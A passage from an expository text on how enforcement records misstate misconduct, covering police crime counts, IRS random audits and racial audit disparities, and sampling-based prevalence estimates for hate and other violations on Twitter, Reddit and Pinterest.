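In Tapp and Coen's survey figures for 2024, the police learned of 75% of car thefts but 41% of burglaries. The older estimates for violence in the table above range from about a fifth of sex offenses to about three-fifths of aggravated assaults. *How Effective Are Police?* (Baughman, 2020) compares estimated totals directly with police counts. A cleared offense is one that police have closed, usually by an arrest.

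| Offense | Estimated offenses | Police count | Police count as share of estimate | Cleared, as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 734,630 | 127,258 | 17% | 6% |
| Robbery | 573,100 | 260,709 | 45% | 14% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,058,040 | 745,238 | 70% | 37% |
| Burglary | 2,639,620 | 1,128,351 | 43% | 6% |
| Other theft | 10,329,210 | 4,812,405 | 47% | 9% |
| Car theft | 534,010 | 701,248 | 131% | 18% |

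The police count for car theft exceeds the estimate, probably because police also record vehicles stolen from businesses, which a household survey leaves out. The figure for rape partly reflects a difference in definition, since the estimate includes sexual assaults that the police category does not. These ratios are rough, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 17% and 131%.

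Homicide records reflect conduct most closely. A killing usually leaves a body, and state laws require a medical examiner or coroner to investigate, whatever the police conclude. The United States therefore has a count from death certificates as well as the FBI's count from police reports. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Nation’s Two Measures of Homicide*, the death certificate count is consistently somewhat higher, but both counts show similar national trends. The gaps are larger for individual states, partly because police departments report to the FBI voluntarily and partly because death certificates usually assign a killing to the state where the victim lived.

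Car theft is the other strong case, because owners report it to claim insurance. That motive has little to do with trust in the police, and it applies even in districts that patrols rarely visit. It is weaker for old cars without theft coverage, so records may still miss more thefts in poor areas. Britain's Office for National Statistics similarly treats vehicle offenses and robbery in England and Wales as well reported and accurately recorded. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) considers police records more informative than the victim survey for homicide and knife crime, which are too rare for a household survey to measure well. For many other crimes, it considers police records a better indicator of police activity than of crime trends.

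Whether a record is good enough also depends on its use. American police hear of only about half of robberies, yet their count has followed much the same long-term trend as the victim survey. Comparing two cities also requires assuming that victims in both report equally often, and national trends can't show that.

Combining well-reported and poorly reported crimes in one total loses much of this information. The FBI chose its original "index crimes" in 1929 partly because victims generally reported them. But *SRS Overview*, a guide to the data, points out that theft dominates the total. In 2017 the police recorded 5.5 million thefts and 1.25 million violent index crimes. If victims had reported 10% more thefts that year, with no change in the number committed, the total would have risen by 550,000, nearly half the number of violent crimes.

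Police can also have good records of a crime without knowing who committed it. They cleared 9% of vehicle thefts in 2022, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Trends in Motor Vehicle Theft* (2024), and the thieves they caught may well have been younger, less skilled or less lucky than the rest. Homicide is the most reliably counted crime, but its clearance rate was about 50%, and the offender is unknown in roughly 30% of the detailed homicide reports that police send to the FBI.

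## Random tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits some people at random and many more because something about their returns suggests an error, so researchers can compare the two groups. Police rarely search people at random, so researchers had to check police records against surveys and simulations instead.

### How the IRS chooses returns

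Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied the roughly 148 million individual returns filed for tax year 2014. The IRS picked 780,627 of them, or 0.53%, for ordinary audits. It keeps most details of how it chooses returns secret so that taxpayers can't manipulate their chances of being audited.

One program, the Discriminant Function system, scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed significantly. Another, the Dependent Database, looks for people who claim tax credits they don't qualify for. It combines fixed rules with risk scores, draws on child custody and birth records, and selects returns without human review.

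The IRS conducts about 70% of audits by mail. It asks for documents on a few issues and generally disallows the claim if it gets no answer in time. Some of the disallowed claims are valid, because people who qualify for a credit may also fail to answer.

The IRS conducts random audits through its National Research Program, which supplied about 2% of the audited returns for 2014. The IRS traditionally sorted returns into groups by reported income, self-employment and credits claimed, then drew at random within each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. Because returns in some groups are more likely to be selected, analysts weight the results by the inverse of the selection probability.

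The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, and to train the Discriminant Function. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS doesn't train that model on the results of ordinary audits. Auditing many restaurant owners one year therefore doesn't by itself raise restaurant owners' scores the next, whereas extra patrols did raise PredPol's forecasts.

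### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Suppose that 12% of the population is Black, and that a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, their surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in their block group. The odds that the taxpayer is Black are then 12/88 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. This calculation assumes the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is probably not quite true.

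Elzayn and colleagues turned these probabilities into audit rates in two ways. One method counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It understates the gap if Black taxpayers are audited more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates across the estimated probabilities and uses its values at 0% and 100% as the rates for non-Black and Black taxpayers. It overstates the gap if, within each racial group, people with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Both held among about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

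By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second method gives a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

### Claims for the earned income tax credit

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers and was worth up to $6,143 in 2014. If the credit exceeds the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. The IRS audited about 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of everyone else.

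Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but in the study's preferred breakdown this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Another 70% to 73% arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Other reasonable breakdowns attribute between 32% and 83% of the gap to this difference in audit rates.

The selection software for these audits doesn't use race. Black claimants might still have underpaid more tax, but ordinary audits can't be used to check this because they cover only the people the IRS selected. The study therefore used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, some of which were of claimants. Black claimants tended to have larger underpayments. But when Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants with similar underpayments, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants at every level of underpayment. The claimants with the very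 largest underpayments were disproportionately non-Black.

### Unpaid tax or overclaimed credits

To find out why the gap arose, Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population whose errors were already known. They then worked out which 1.45% of them the IRS would audit under each of four rules. Two rules ranked returns by their true errors, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from information available before an audit. The table uses the first method of estimating race.

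| Rule for choosing claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most unpaid tax (true) | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most unpaid tax (predicted) | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest credit overclaims (true) | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest credit overclaims (predicted) | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The gap reverses when the audit selection rule targets all unpaid tax. When the rule targets predicted credit overclaims, the audit rates come close to the real ones. Government documents also describe the Dependent Database's purpose as finding ineligible credit claims, so the choice of objective probably explains much of the gap.

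An overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit, but hidden business income has no such limit. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit. Of the returns with the most unpaid tax, 86% understated business income, and the average underpayment was $22,578. Of the returns with the largest overclaims, 80% listed a child or other dependent the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and the average underpayment was $9,595.

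Errors about dependents were more common on Black taxpayers' returns (26.6%) than on other taxpayers' returns (16.3%). Family structure may be part of the reason. A man who lives with his unmarried partner and helps support her child generally can't claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

Prediction errors widened the gap further, from 1.08 percentage points with true overclaims to 1.75 with predicted ones. The birth records the IRS consults list no father for 53.6% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 36.9% on other claimants' returns, which makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is entitled to claim his child.

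The IRS could also try to catch as many returns with errors as possible, even if the errors are small. Elzayn and colleagues tested this by ranking returns by the chance of an error above $100 instead of by expected dollars. The change raised Black claimants' relative audit rate when the target was all unpaid tax, but lowered it when the target was credit overclaims. It therefore doesn't explain the racial gap, but Emily Black and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found that models of this kind shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers.

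Both prediction rules were trained on the same random audits, so better sampling wouldn't have settled which one the IRS should use. The choice depends on whether a wrongly claimed child matters as much as hidden business income, and on what the agency can afford. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Switching to the rule that predicts unpaid tax would make the same number of audits cost roughly ten times as much, but the extra unpaid tax found would exceed the extra cost.

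The IRS is under political pressure to look for overclaims. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. But Congress doesn't require the IRS to pursue overclaims ahead of other errors, and errors in sole proprietors' income cost far more. The IRS put those at $80 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, compared with $28 billion for earned income credit errors.

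The objective also affects how common misconduct appears in audit records. If the IRS chose claimants by predicted overclaims, 31% of the audited returns would have understated business income, compared with 84% if it chose them by predicted unpaid tax. Among all claimants, about 18% understate business income.

### The price of a random audit

Random audits burden even people who did nothing wrong. In *Compensate Taxpayers for "No Change" National Research Program Audits* (2024), the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, calls those selected "guinea pigs" who often pay for professional help, spend considerable time gathering documents and go through the stress of an audit. The paper asks Congress to compensate those whose audits lead to no change. According to the Advocate, proposals at a 1995 hearing on the audit program's predecessor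 included paying the people selected and waiving any tax the audits uncovered.

Random audits also find less money. Henderson and colleagues measured the difference by replaying the program's audits from 2006 to 2014. For each year, they used a selection method to choose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and estimate the average underpayment in the whole group. They repeated this 20 times. The last two columns show how far the estimate was off on average across the runs (bias) and how much it varied between them (standard deviation).

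| Selection method | Tax found | Audits with under $200 to collect | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted, plus 10% random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Henderson and colleagues propose their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling. It uses a model to predict the underpayment on each return and sorts the returns into bins by risk. It picks riskier bins more often, then draws a return at random from that bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the IRS can weight the results, as in the repaired patrol record.

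The method finds more than three times as much tax as random selection and has almost no bias, but its estimates vary a lot. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, is about 25%, compared with 15% for random selection and 10% for the method with 10% random audits, which does so well because its model reuses data from earlier years. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. That seems reasonable for an official statistic, though an agency that only wanted a rough figure might prefer the biased method.

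The IRS has been moving toward a mix of random and targeted audits in its research sample. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, reports that the random sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 3,400 for 2016, as resources declined. For 2021, the IRS used AI models to help choose 4,000 returns. It drew 1,500 at random from groups that together covered all returns, and picked the other 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax by a large amount.

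The new sample has included fewer than 500 earned income credit returns a year, down from more than 2,500, so anyone repeating the racial disparity study would have much less data. To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is exploring whether to add data from ordinary audits to its tax gap estimates. This would bring back the selection problem that random audits avoid, unless the IRS can correct for how it chose those audits.

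### Income that examiners don't find

Examiners can miss hidden income even when returns are chosen at random. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of what individuals underreport. For 2014 to 2016, their findings implied that underreporting by individuals left $145 billion a year in tax unpaid, and the IRS raised that figure to $278 billion to account for what the examiners missed.

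The IRS made the adjustment by comparing examiners with one another. If the best examiner finds twice as much hidden income as the average one on comparable returns, the IRS assumes that the average examiner missed half. The estimate omits income that every examiner misses, and it can rise if an examiner wrongly reports errors. GAO notes that the IRS hadn't investigated why examiners miss so much, and the IRS can't check by auditing the same taxpayer twice.

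The gaps in random audits are probably largest where nobody but the taxpayer reports the income to the IRS. Taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when employers or others report it in detail, but about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. Income from partnerships and offshore accounts is especially hard to trace. In a pilot on people with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different possible problems than the program's usual examiners did. A random sample of returns also leaves out people who never file one.

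GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) simulated losses from detected fraud, undetected fraud and untaxed work in the shadow economy, and estimated the total at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. The upper figure is more than twice the lower one, even though GAO had two decades of random audits to draw on.

These blind spots matter less for the racial comparison, because examiners' known errors are concentrated on the returns of people with high incomes. The comparison could still be distorted if examiners missed more on one group's returns than on the other's.

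### Changes at the IRS since 2023

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. That September, the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee that its own ongoing research had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised to cut mail audits of refundable credits substantially. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was testing two other ways to select claimants.

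The IRS planned to move those resources to wealthy people, large corporations and complex partnerships. It later lost thousands of auditors, and NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that partnership audits fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, defended its record, saying technology helps it target audits more efficiently. According to GAO, by August 2025 the IRS had documented most of its AI sampling method but had paused work on a process for validating the models.

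In *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, Hood (2026) finds that audits still fall mostly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, while people with middle incomes are the least likely to be audited. But before an audit, the IRS knows only the income that people report. The random audits for 2014 and 2015 found that about 37% of taxpayers who had reported losses or no income belonged in a higher income group, so some of the "poorest" taxpayers in such figures may not be poor.

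## Posts sampled on Twitter, Reddit and Pinterest

A social media company, like a tax agency, can draw a random sample from a complete file. Inspecting a post also takes far less work than auditing a tax return, since an annotator can read it in seconds without involving its author. Meta publishes prevalence estimates from samples of posts on its own platforms, and outside researchers have sampled posts from Twitter and Reddit. Those researchers also checked what share of the violations they found had been taken down, which directly estimates the detection rate multiplied by the recording rate.

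### One day of posts on Twitter

In September 2022, researchers collected every public tweet posted worldwide in 24 hours, about 375 million including retweets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 540,000 original tweets from this collection, each labeled by three trained native speakers. The sample covers eight languages and, separately, four countries where most tweets were in English. For each language and country, the researchers drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with each tweet's chance of selection proportional to the likes, replies and shares it had received within ten minutes.

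The annotators followed Twitter's policy and labeled a tweet hateful if it attacked a group defined by a trait such as race, religion or gender, or promoted violence against it. Insults that didn't target such a group counted as offensive, and the policy allowed them. Of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, 706 (0.29%) were hateful. Scaling each language up to its actual volume gives about 225,000 hateful tweets a day.

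Five months later, in February 2023, Tonneau and colleagues checked which of the tweets were still online and found that 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Another 11.8% had disappeared individually, and Twitter's data don't show whether the company or the user deleted them. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets.

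Collection began about ten minutes after each tweet appeared, so the dataset leaves out anything Twitter removed sooner. Tonneau and colleagues searched it for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group, and found five tweets that used them sincerely. Even a crude keyword filter would have caught those, so Twitter probably wasn't removing much hate in the first ten minutes.

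### Hate, scams and adult content

Ordinary tweets disappear too, because people delete them and Twitter suspends accounts for spam. To find out whether hate made removal more likely, Tonneau and colleagues compared hateful tweets with neutral ones in the same language, adjusting for features such as account age and follower count. They did the same for scams and adult content, which annotators had labeled in a third of the random sample.

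| Kind of tweet | Gone after five months | Difference from comparable neutral tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 20.4% | +0.2 points |
| Adult content | 50.0% | +17 points |
| Scam | 56.5% | +29 points |

The estimate for hate varied between 0.2 and 2.8 points depending on the adjustments. On the full random sample it was 2.6 points, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 5.6. The difference in suspensions was also small without any adjustment. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users whose sampled tweets included hate and 8.2% of the others.

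Tweets that called for violence disappeared no more often than other hateful tweets, but only 60 tweets called for violence, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 15 percentage points. Hateful tweets that drew a lot of early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear than those that drew little.

The higher removal rates for scams and adult content came almost entirely from account suspensions. Many of the suspended accounts were new and had few followers, and Twitter may have been looking for automated accounts more than reviewing individual tweets. Adjusting for signs of automation and other account features reduced both differences by about a quarter, so the type of content still seems to have affected removal.

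Suspensions are an especially poor guide to hate when we compare languages. Twitter suspended 27% of the sampled users who wrote in Arabic and 2% of those who wrote in Spanish. Yet hate was less common in Arabic tweets (0.25%) than in Spanish ones (0.32%), and annotators found only slightly more adult content in Arabic. Ordinary spam, which they didn't label, could explain much of the gap in suspensions.

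Enforcement also depends on whether anyone reports a post. ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) describes an experiment in which Rafael Jiménez-Durán sampled 6,000 hateful tweets and reported a randomly chosen half to Twitter. Twitter then took action against the reported users more often than against the rest. The two halves differed in content only by chance, so the reports caused the difference in enforcement.

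Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, about five weeks after people posted these tweets and three months before the check. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low removal rate mostly to the earlier management, since platforms probably do most of their enforcement within a few weeks of a post. The new management reinstated some suspended accounts, which could have made removal look rarer than it was, but only 31 of the nearly 400,000 sampled authors were reinstated, and none of their sampled tweets were hateful. The new management may still account for some of the result, because a single check can't show when each tweet was removed, and the result doesn't describe moderation on X today.

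### Twitter's own figures

The company's reports gave a very different impression. Of the 14 kinds of violation Twitter listed for the first half of 2022, hateful conduct ranked first for content removed, with 1,527,442 pieces, and second for accounts acted on, with 1,085,651. Tonneau and colleagues note that hate was also among the categories with the most enforcement in the report for the previous six months.

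Both sets of figures can be right, because hate could top the company's list even if most of it stayed online. If users posted 225,000 hateful tweets on every day of that half-year, they posted about 41 million in the eight languages alone, and 1.5 million removals would be less than 4% of them. The comparison is rough because one September day may not be typical and suspending an account also takes its other tweets offline. The list also has no row for spam or scams, which disappeared most often in the audit.

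A published estimate of Twitter's removal rate is close to this figure. According to *Content moderation and welfare*, the registration of an experiment on attitudes to moderation, Twitter removed 3.6% of hateful tweets, or banned their authors, within a month.

Another Twitter figure reflects enforcement but is easy to mistake for prevalence. Search Engine Journal's *Twitter Transparency Report Shows Dark Side Of Social Media* quotes the company as saying that the tweets it had users remove in late 2021 accounted for less than 0.1% of all views. That figure includes only violations that Twitter caught, so it would have fallen to zero if the company had stopped moderating.

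Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low removal rate more to staffing than to technology. They simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and engagement, and moderators read from the top of the list. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, this system would have prevented about a quarter of early engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. The share would have been meaningful in English, French and German but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of this engagement in all eight languages would have cost about 7.9% of the company's annual revenue.

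If they are right, budget decisions largely determined the probability of detecting hate, with different results in each language. The real removal rates neither confirm nor rule out these differences between languages, because with 32 to 181 hateful tweets per language, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more.

### Ninety-seven Reddit communities

Volunteers do most of the moderation on Reddit, in thousands of communities called subreddits. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) examined 97 of the most popular subreddits for violations of eight norms that moderators enforce almost everywhere on the site. An earlier study had derived these norms from removed comments. They forbid personal attacks, bigotry, misogynistic or vulgar slurs, inflammatory political claims, links to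 pornography, abuse of moderators, attacks on Reddit itself, and telling others that they are too sensitive.

Most comments break no norm, so labeling a purely random sample would have wasted most of the annotators' time. Park and colleagues first ran random comments through 97 classifiers, each trained to predict what the moderators of one subreddit would remove. They flagged a comment if at least 80 of the classifiers predicted removal. Three annotators then read a random selection of the flagged comments from each subreddit. The share of violations is

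share flagged × share of flagged comments that violate + share not flagged × share of unflagged comments that violate

In r/videos, for example, the classifiers flagged about 25% of comments, and annotators confirmed about 20% of those as violations. About 1% of unflagged comments were also violations. The estimated share of comments that were violations is therefore 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 5.8%.

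The second term matters because the classifiers were trained on past removals and could miss violations that moderators tended to ignore. It makes up about an eighth of the estimate in r/videos. Park and colleagues measured it by reading a sample of unflagged comments themselves, so the estimate includes violations the classifiers missed, though with more uncertainty. It would still leave out any kind of misconduct that moderators never removed, because none of the eight norms would cover it.

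From May 2016 to March 2017, 6.25% of the comments left online broke at least one norm, compared with 4.28% in the last three weeks of December 2020. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of violating comments in the first period and 10.54% in the second.

These figures imply that removals rose while violations fell. Including the comments that moderators removed, violations fell from 639 to 444 per 10,000 comments. Multiplying by the removal rates gives about 31 removed violations per 10,000 comments in the first period and 47 in the second. Judging by removals alone, a reader would conclude that misconduct had risen by half, when it had fallen by almost a third.

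The size of that fall is uncertain. The 2020 estimate has a margin of error from 2.5% to 6.3%, which overlaps with the earlier one, and covers three weeks around Christmas. Park and colleagues also followed the communities that had been most popular in 2016, so they may have missed some troublemakers who moved to newer ones.

Moderators missed some kinds of violation far more often than others. The table shows the share of violations they removed in 2016 and 2017 for the five kinds that Park and colleagues report in detail.

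| Violation | Removed |
|---|---|
| Links to pornography | 34.5% |
| Abusing or criticizing moderators | 26.2% |
| Telling someone they are too sensitive | 12.9% |
| Inflammatory political claims | 4.3% |
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs | 4.1% |

Moderators removed 34.5% of pornographic links and 4.1% of misogynistic or vulgar slurs. By 2020 they were removing 45% of pornographic links. A simple filter can recognize the address of a pornographic site, while deciding whether a political comment is inflammatory takes judgment. Moderators presumably also notice abuse directed at themselves.

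The number of violations that remain online also depends on enforcement. In 2016 and 2017, violations made up 14.5% of the comments left in r/politics but only 0.9% in r/AskHistorians. Subreddits with more moderators per comment tended to have fewer remaining violations. The moderators may have removed more violations or discouraged people from posting them, or the subject may have attracted calmer people. A low share of remaining violations doesn't prove that a community's members behave well. Removal makes little difference to the figure for Reddit as a whole, because moderators removed so few violations that adding them back raises the 2016 share only from 6.25% to 6.39%.

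### Pinterest's daily estimate

Counting posts gives equal weight to a post that a million people saw and one that nobody saw. On Twitter, 67% of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% drew 80% of the engagement. Pinterest therefore measures prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content, a method described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026).

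A random sample would contain very few violations, so Pinterest finds more of them by using the risk scores its safety models already give content. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that no item has a chance of zero. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median.

The risk score never decides whether an item counts as a violation. A large language model that can also read images makes that decision, using the written policy, and experts check samples of its work. Pinterest then estimates prevalence as

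θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sums run over the sampled items, *Cᵢ* is the number of views an item received that day, *Yᵢ* is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if not, and *pᵢ* is its chance of selection on each draw. This is inverse-probability weighting again. Because *pᵢ* is proportional to views multiplied by risk score, the views cancel in *Cᵢ*/*pᵢ*, and each item ends up with a weight of one divided by its risk score.

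Suppose Pinterest shows 10,000 images, each viewed 100 times. The software gives 1,000 of them a risk score ten times as high as the rest. Fifty of these high-risk images break the policy, as do ten of the other 9,000, so the true prevalence is 0.6%. A sample of 1,900, weighted by risk score, would contain about 1,000 high-risk draws with 50 violations and 900 low-risk draws with one violation.

| | Draws | Violations | Weight | Weighted draws | Weighted violations |
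|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Low risk | 900 | 1 | 10 | 9,000 | 10 |
| Total | 1,900 | 51 | | 10,000 | 60 |

The unweighted share of violations is 2.7%, more than four times too high. The weighted share is 0.6%, which is correct. A random sample of the same size would have contained only about 11 violations. In production, the share of violations in Pinterest's samples was 6 to 11 times higher with sampling by risk score than with sampling by views alone.

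Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate unstable, like the estimate for districts that patrols rarely visited. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the scores narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but raising them to the fourth power made the margin almost three times as wide as it was with the unchanged scores.

Another simulation used risk scores that were much worse at recognizing violations. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the margin of error grew by 63%. If a company's detection software got worse, its removal count would change, while this estimate would only become less precise.

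Dobi and colleagues report that the prevalence of violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. People who seek out forbidden content have little reason to report it, and rare violations produce too few reports to show a trend. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels confidential and doesn't give the size of the correlation, so outsiders can't tell how misleading user reports would be as a measure of prevalence.

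Content that Pinterest blocks before anyone sees it gets no views, so it adds nothing to prevalence. If users uploaded twice as many forbidden images and Pinterest blocked all the extra ones, prevalence wouldn't change. Prevalence measures what people see after enforcement. To estimate what users post, Pinterest would also have to count the blocked uploads.

### False positives among rare violations

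The labels contain errors too, and when violations are rare, even a very small error rate can distort the estimate. Let θ be the true prevalence, *r* the share of violations that the language model recognizes (its recall), and *f* the share of acceptable content that it wrongly labels as violating (its false positive rate). The measured prevalence is

measured = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

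θ = (measured − f) / (r − f)

Suppose Pinterest measures a prevalence of 0.2% using a model with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%. The true prevalence is then (0.002 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.11%. Out of a million views, about 1,112 would be of violating content, and the model would flag 1,001 of them. It would also wrongly flag 999 of the other 998,888 views. About half of the 2,000 flagged views would therefore be mistakes, even though the model correctly classifies 99.9% of acceptable content.

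The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *f*. If experts checked 10,000 acceptable items and found ten that the model had mislabeled, the false positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.04% to 0.16%. The true prevalence could then be anywhere from about 0.18% down to 0.04%. Pinterest would have to check far more acceptable content to narrow that range.

Changes in the false positive rate can also look like changes in conduct. If *f* rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, measured prevalence would rise from 0.20% to 0.21%, a 5% increase. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, that is about the smallest weekly change the system can reliably detect. When an unexpected increase triggers an alert, the company therefore relabels the same items and has experts examine the most influential ones before accepting the change as real.

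Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only when false positives make up a substantial part of it. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting once *f* exceeds a tenth of measured prevalence. In the example, *f* is half of measured prevalence. They also advise estimating the error rates from a sample drawn in the same way as the main one, because the model may make more mistakes on popular or risky content than on a convenient set of test images.

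### Annotators and contestable rules

The correction assumes that experts know which content really breaks the policy. But rules against hate or harassment are open to interpretation, and an annotator who applies one makes the same kind of judgment as a moderator. The sociologists who treated crime rates as products of police work could also treat prevalence as a product of annotators' work. Random sampling doesn't answer this objection, because annotators still decide which of the sampled posts break the rules.

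The annotators in the Twitter audit often disagreed. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When annotators chose between hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. For scams it averaged 0.25 across languages, even though annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets. Almost all tweets are obviously not scams, so annotators would agree on most of them by chance. If chance agreement were 96%, for example, 97% actual agreement would give a kappa of (0.97 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96), or 0.25.

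The number of scams therefore depends heavily on how many annotators have to agree. Tonneau and colleagues repeated their comparison at three agreement thresholds, using the 80,000 tweets labeled for scams and adult content. The removal columns show the difference from comparable neutral tweets in percentage points.

| Annotators who must agree | Scams | Extra removal, scams | Adult tweets | Extra removal, adult |
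|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 955 | +10 | 2,037 | +13 |
| At least two | 148 | +29 | 1,268 | +17 |
| All three | 34 | +16 | 797 | +21 |

The count of scams varies 28-fold, so any one figure is hard to defend as the true prevalence. The comparison between kinds of tweet is much safer, because at every threshold scams and adult content disappeared much more often than comparable neutral tweets, while hate hardly did.

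The audit's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected labels where necessary. This makes the labels more consistent, but the 0.29% figure for hate then depends a good deal on one person's reading of Twitter's policy.

Ordinary tweets mislabeled as hateful would disappear at the ordinary rate, so labeling errors could have hidden a real tendency to remove hate, but probably not a large one. If the true difference were 29 points, as it was for scams, about 91% of the tweets labeled hateful would have to be ordinary to reduce it to the 2.6 points found in the full sample. Tweets that all three annotators flagged as hateful also didn't disappear more often (20.4%) than those flagged by only one (21.3%). *Content moderation and welfare*, by contrast, reports a higher removal rate for tweets that all annotators called hateful (9.1%) than for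 those that most did (3.6%). Even so, more than 90% of the unanimously hateful tweets were still online after a month.

Park and colleagues reduced disagreement among annotators by training them and admitting only those whose practice answers mostly matched the researchers' own. In a pilot, 8 of 20 people passed. The labels are more consistent partly because people who understood the norms differently didn't take part. Some subreddits allow things that the eight norms forbid. Leaving out 17 subreddits about politics or adult content lowers the 2016 figure from 6.25% to 5.26%, so differences in local rules on those subjects explain only a small part of that figure.

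The choice of rule matters even more when we compare platforms. The violation rate was about 20 times as high on Reddit as on Twitter, but nearly half of the violations on Reddit were personal attacks, which Twitter's hate policy allowed unless they targeted a protected group. We therefore can't use the two rates to tell which platform's users behaved worse.

At Pinterest, experts find that most of the language model's false positives are borderline under the policy. Whether such an item counts as an error or a violation depends on where the experts draw the line. If they moved it so that 500 of the 999 mislabeled views in the earlier example became violations, the true prevalence would rise from 0.11% to 0.16%, even though users had posted and seen the same things.

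## Takedown and report counts after enforcement changed

In January 2025 Meta changed how it enforces its rules but kept publishing both its removal counts and its prevalence estimates, so we can compare how the two changed afterward. The CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for reports of online child sexual exploitation, has been through similar changes, but it has no prevalence estimate to compare with its counts.

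### Meta's removals and prevalence in early 2025

Meta's software searched for a wide range of violations before the change. Since then it has concentrated on illegal and severe content, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and the company relies more on user reports for lesser violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it also turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence required to remove content. Records of bullying and hate therefore depend more on user reports, and less on Meta's own detection, than they did in 2024.

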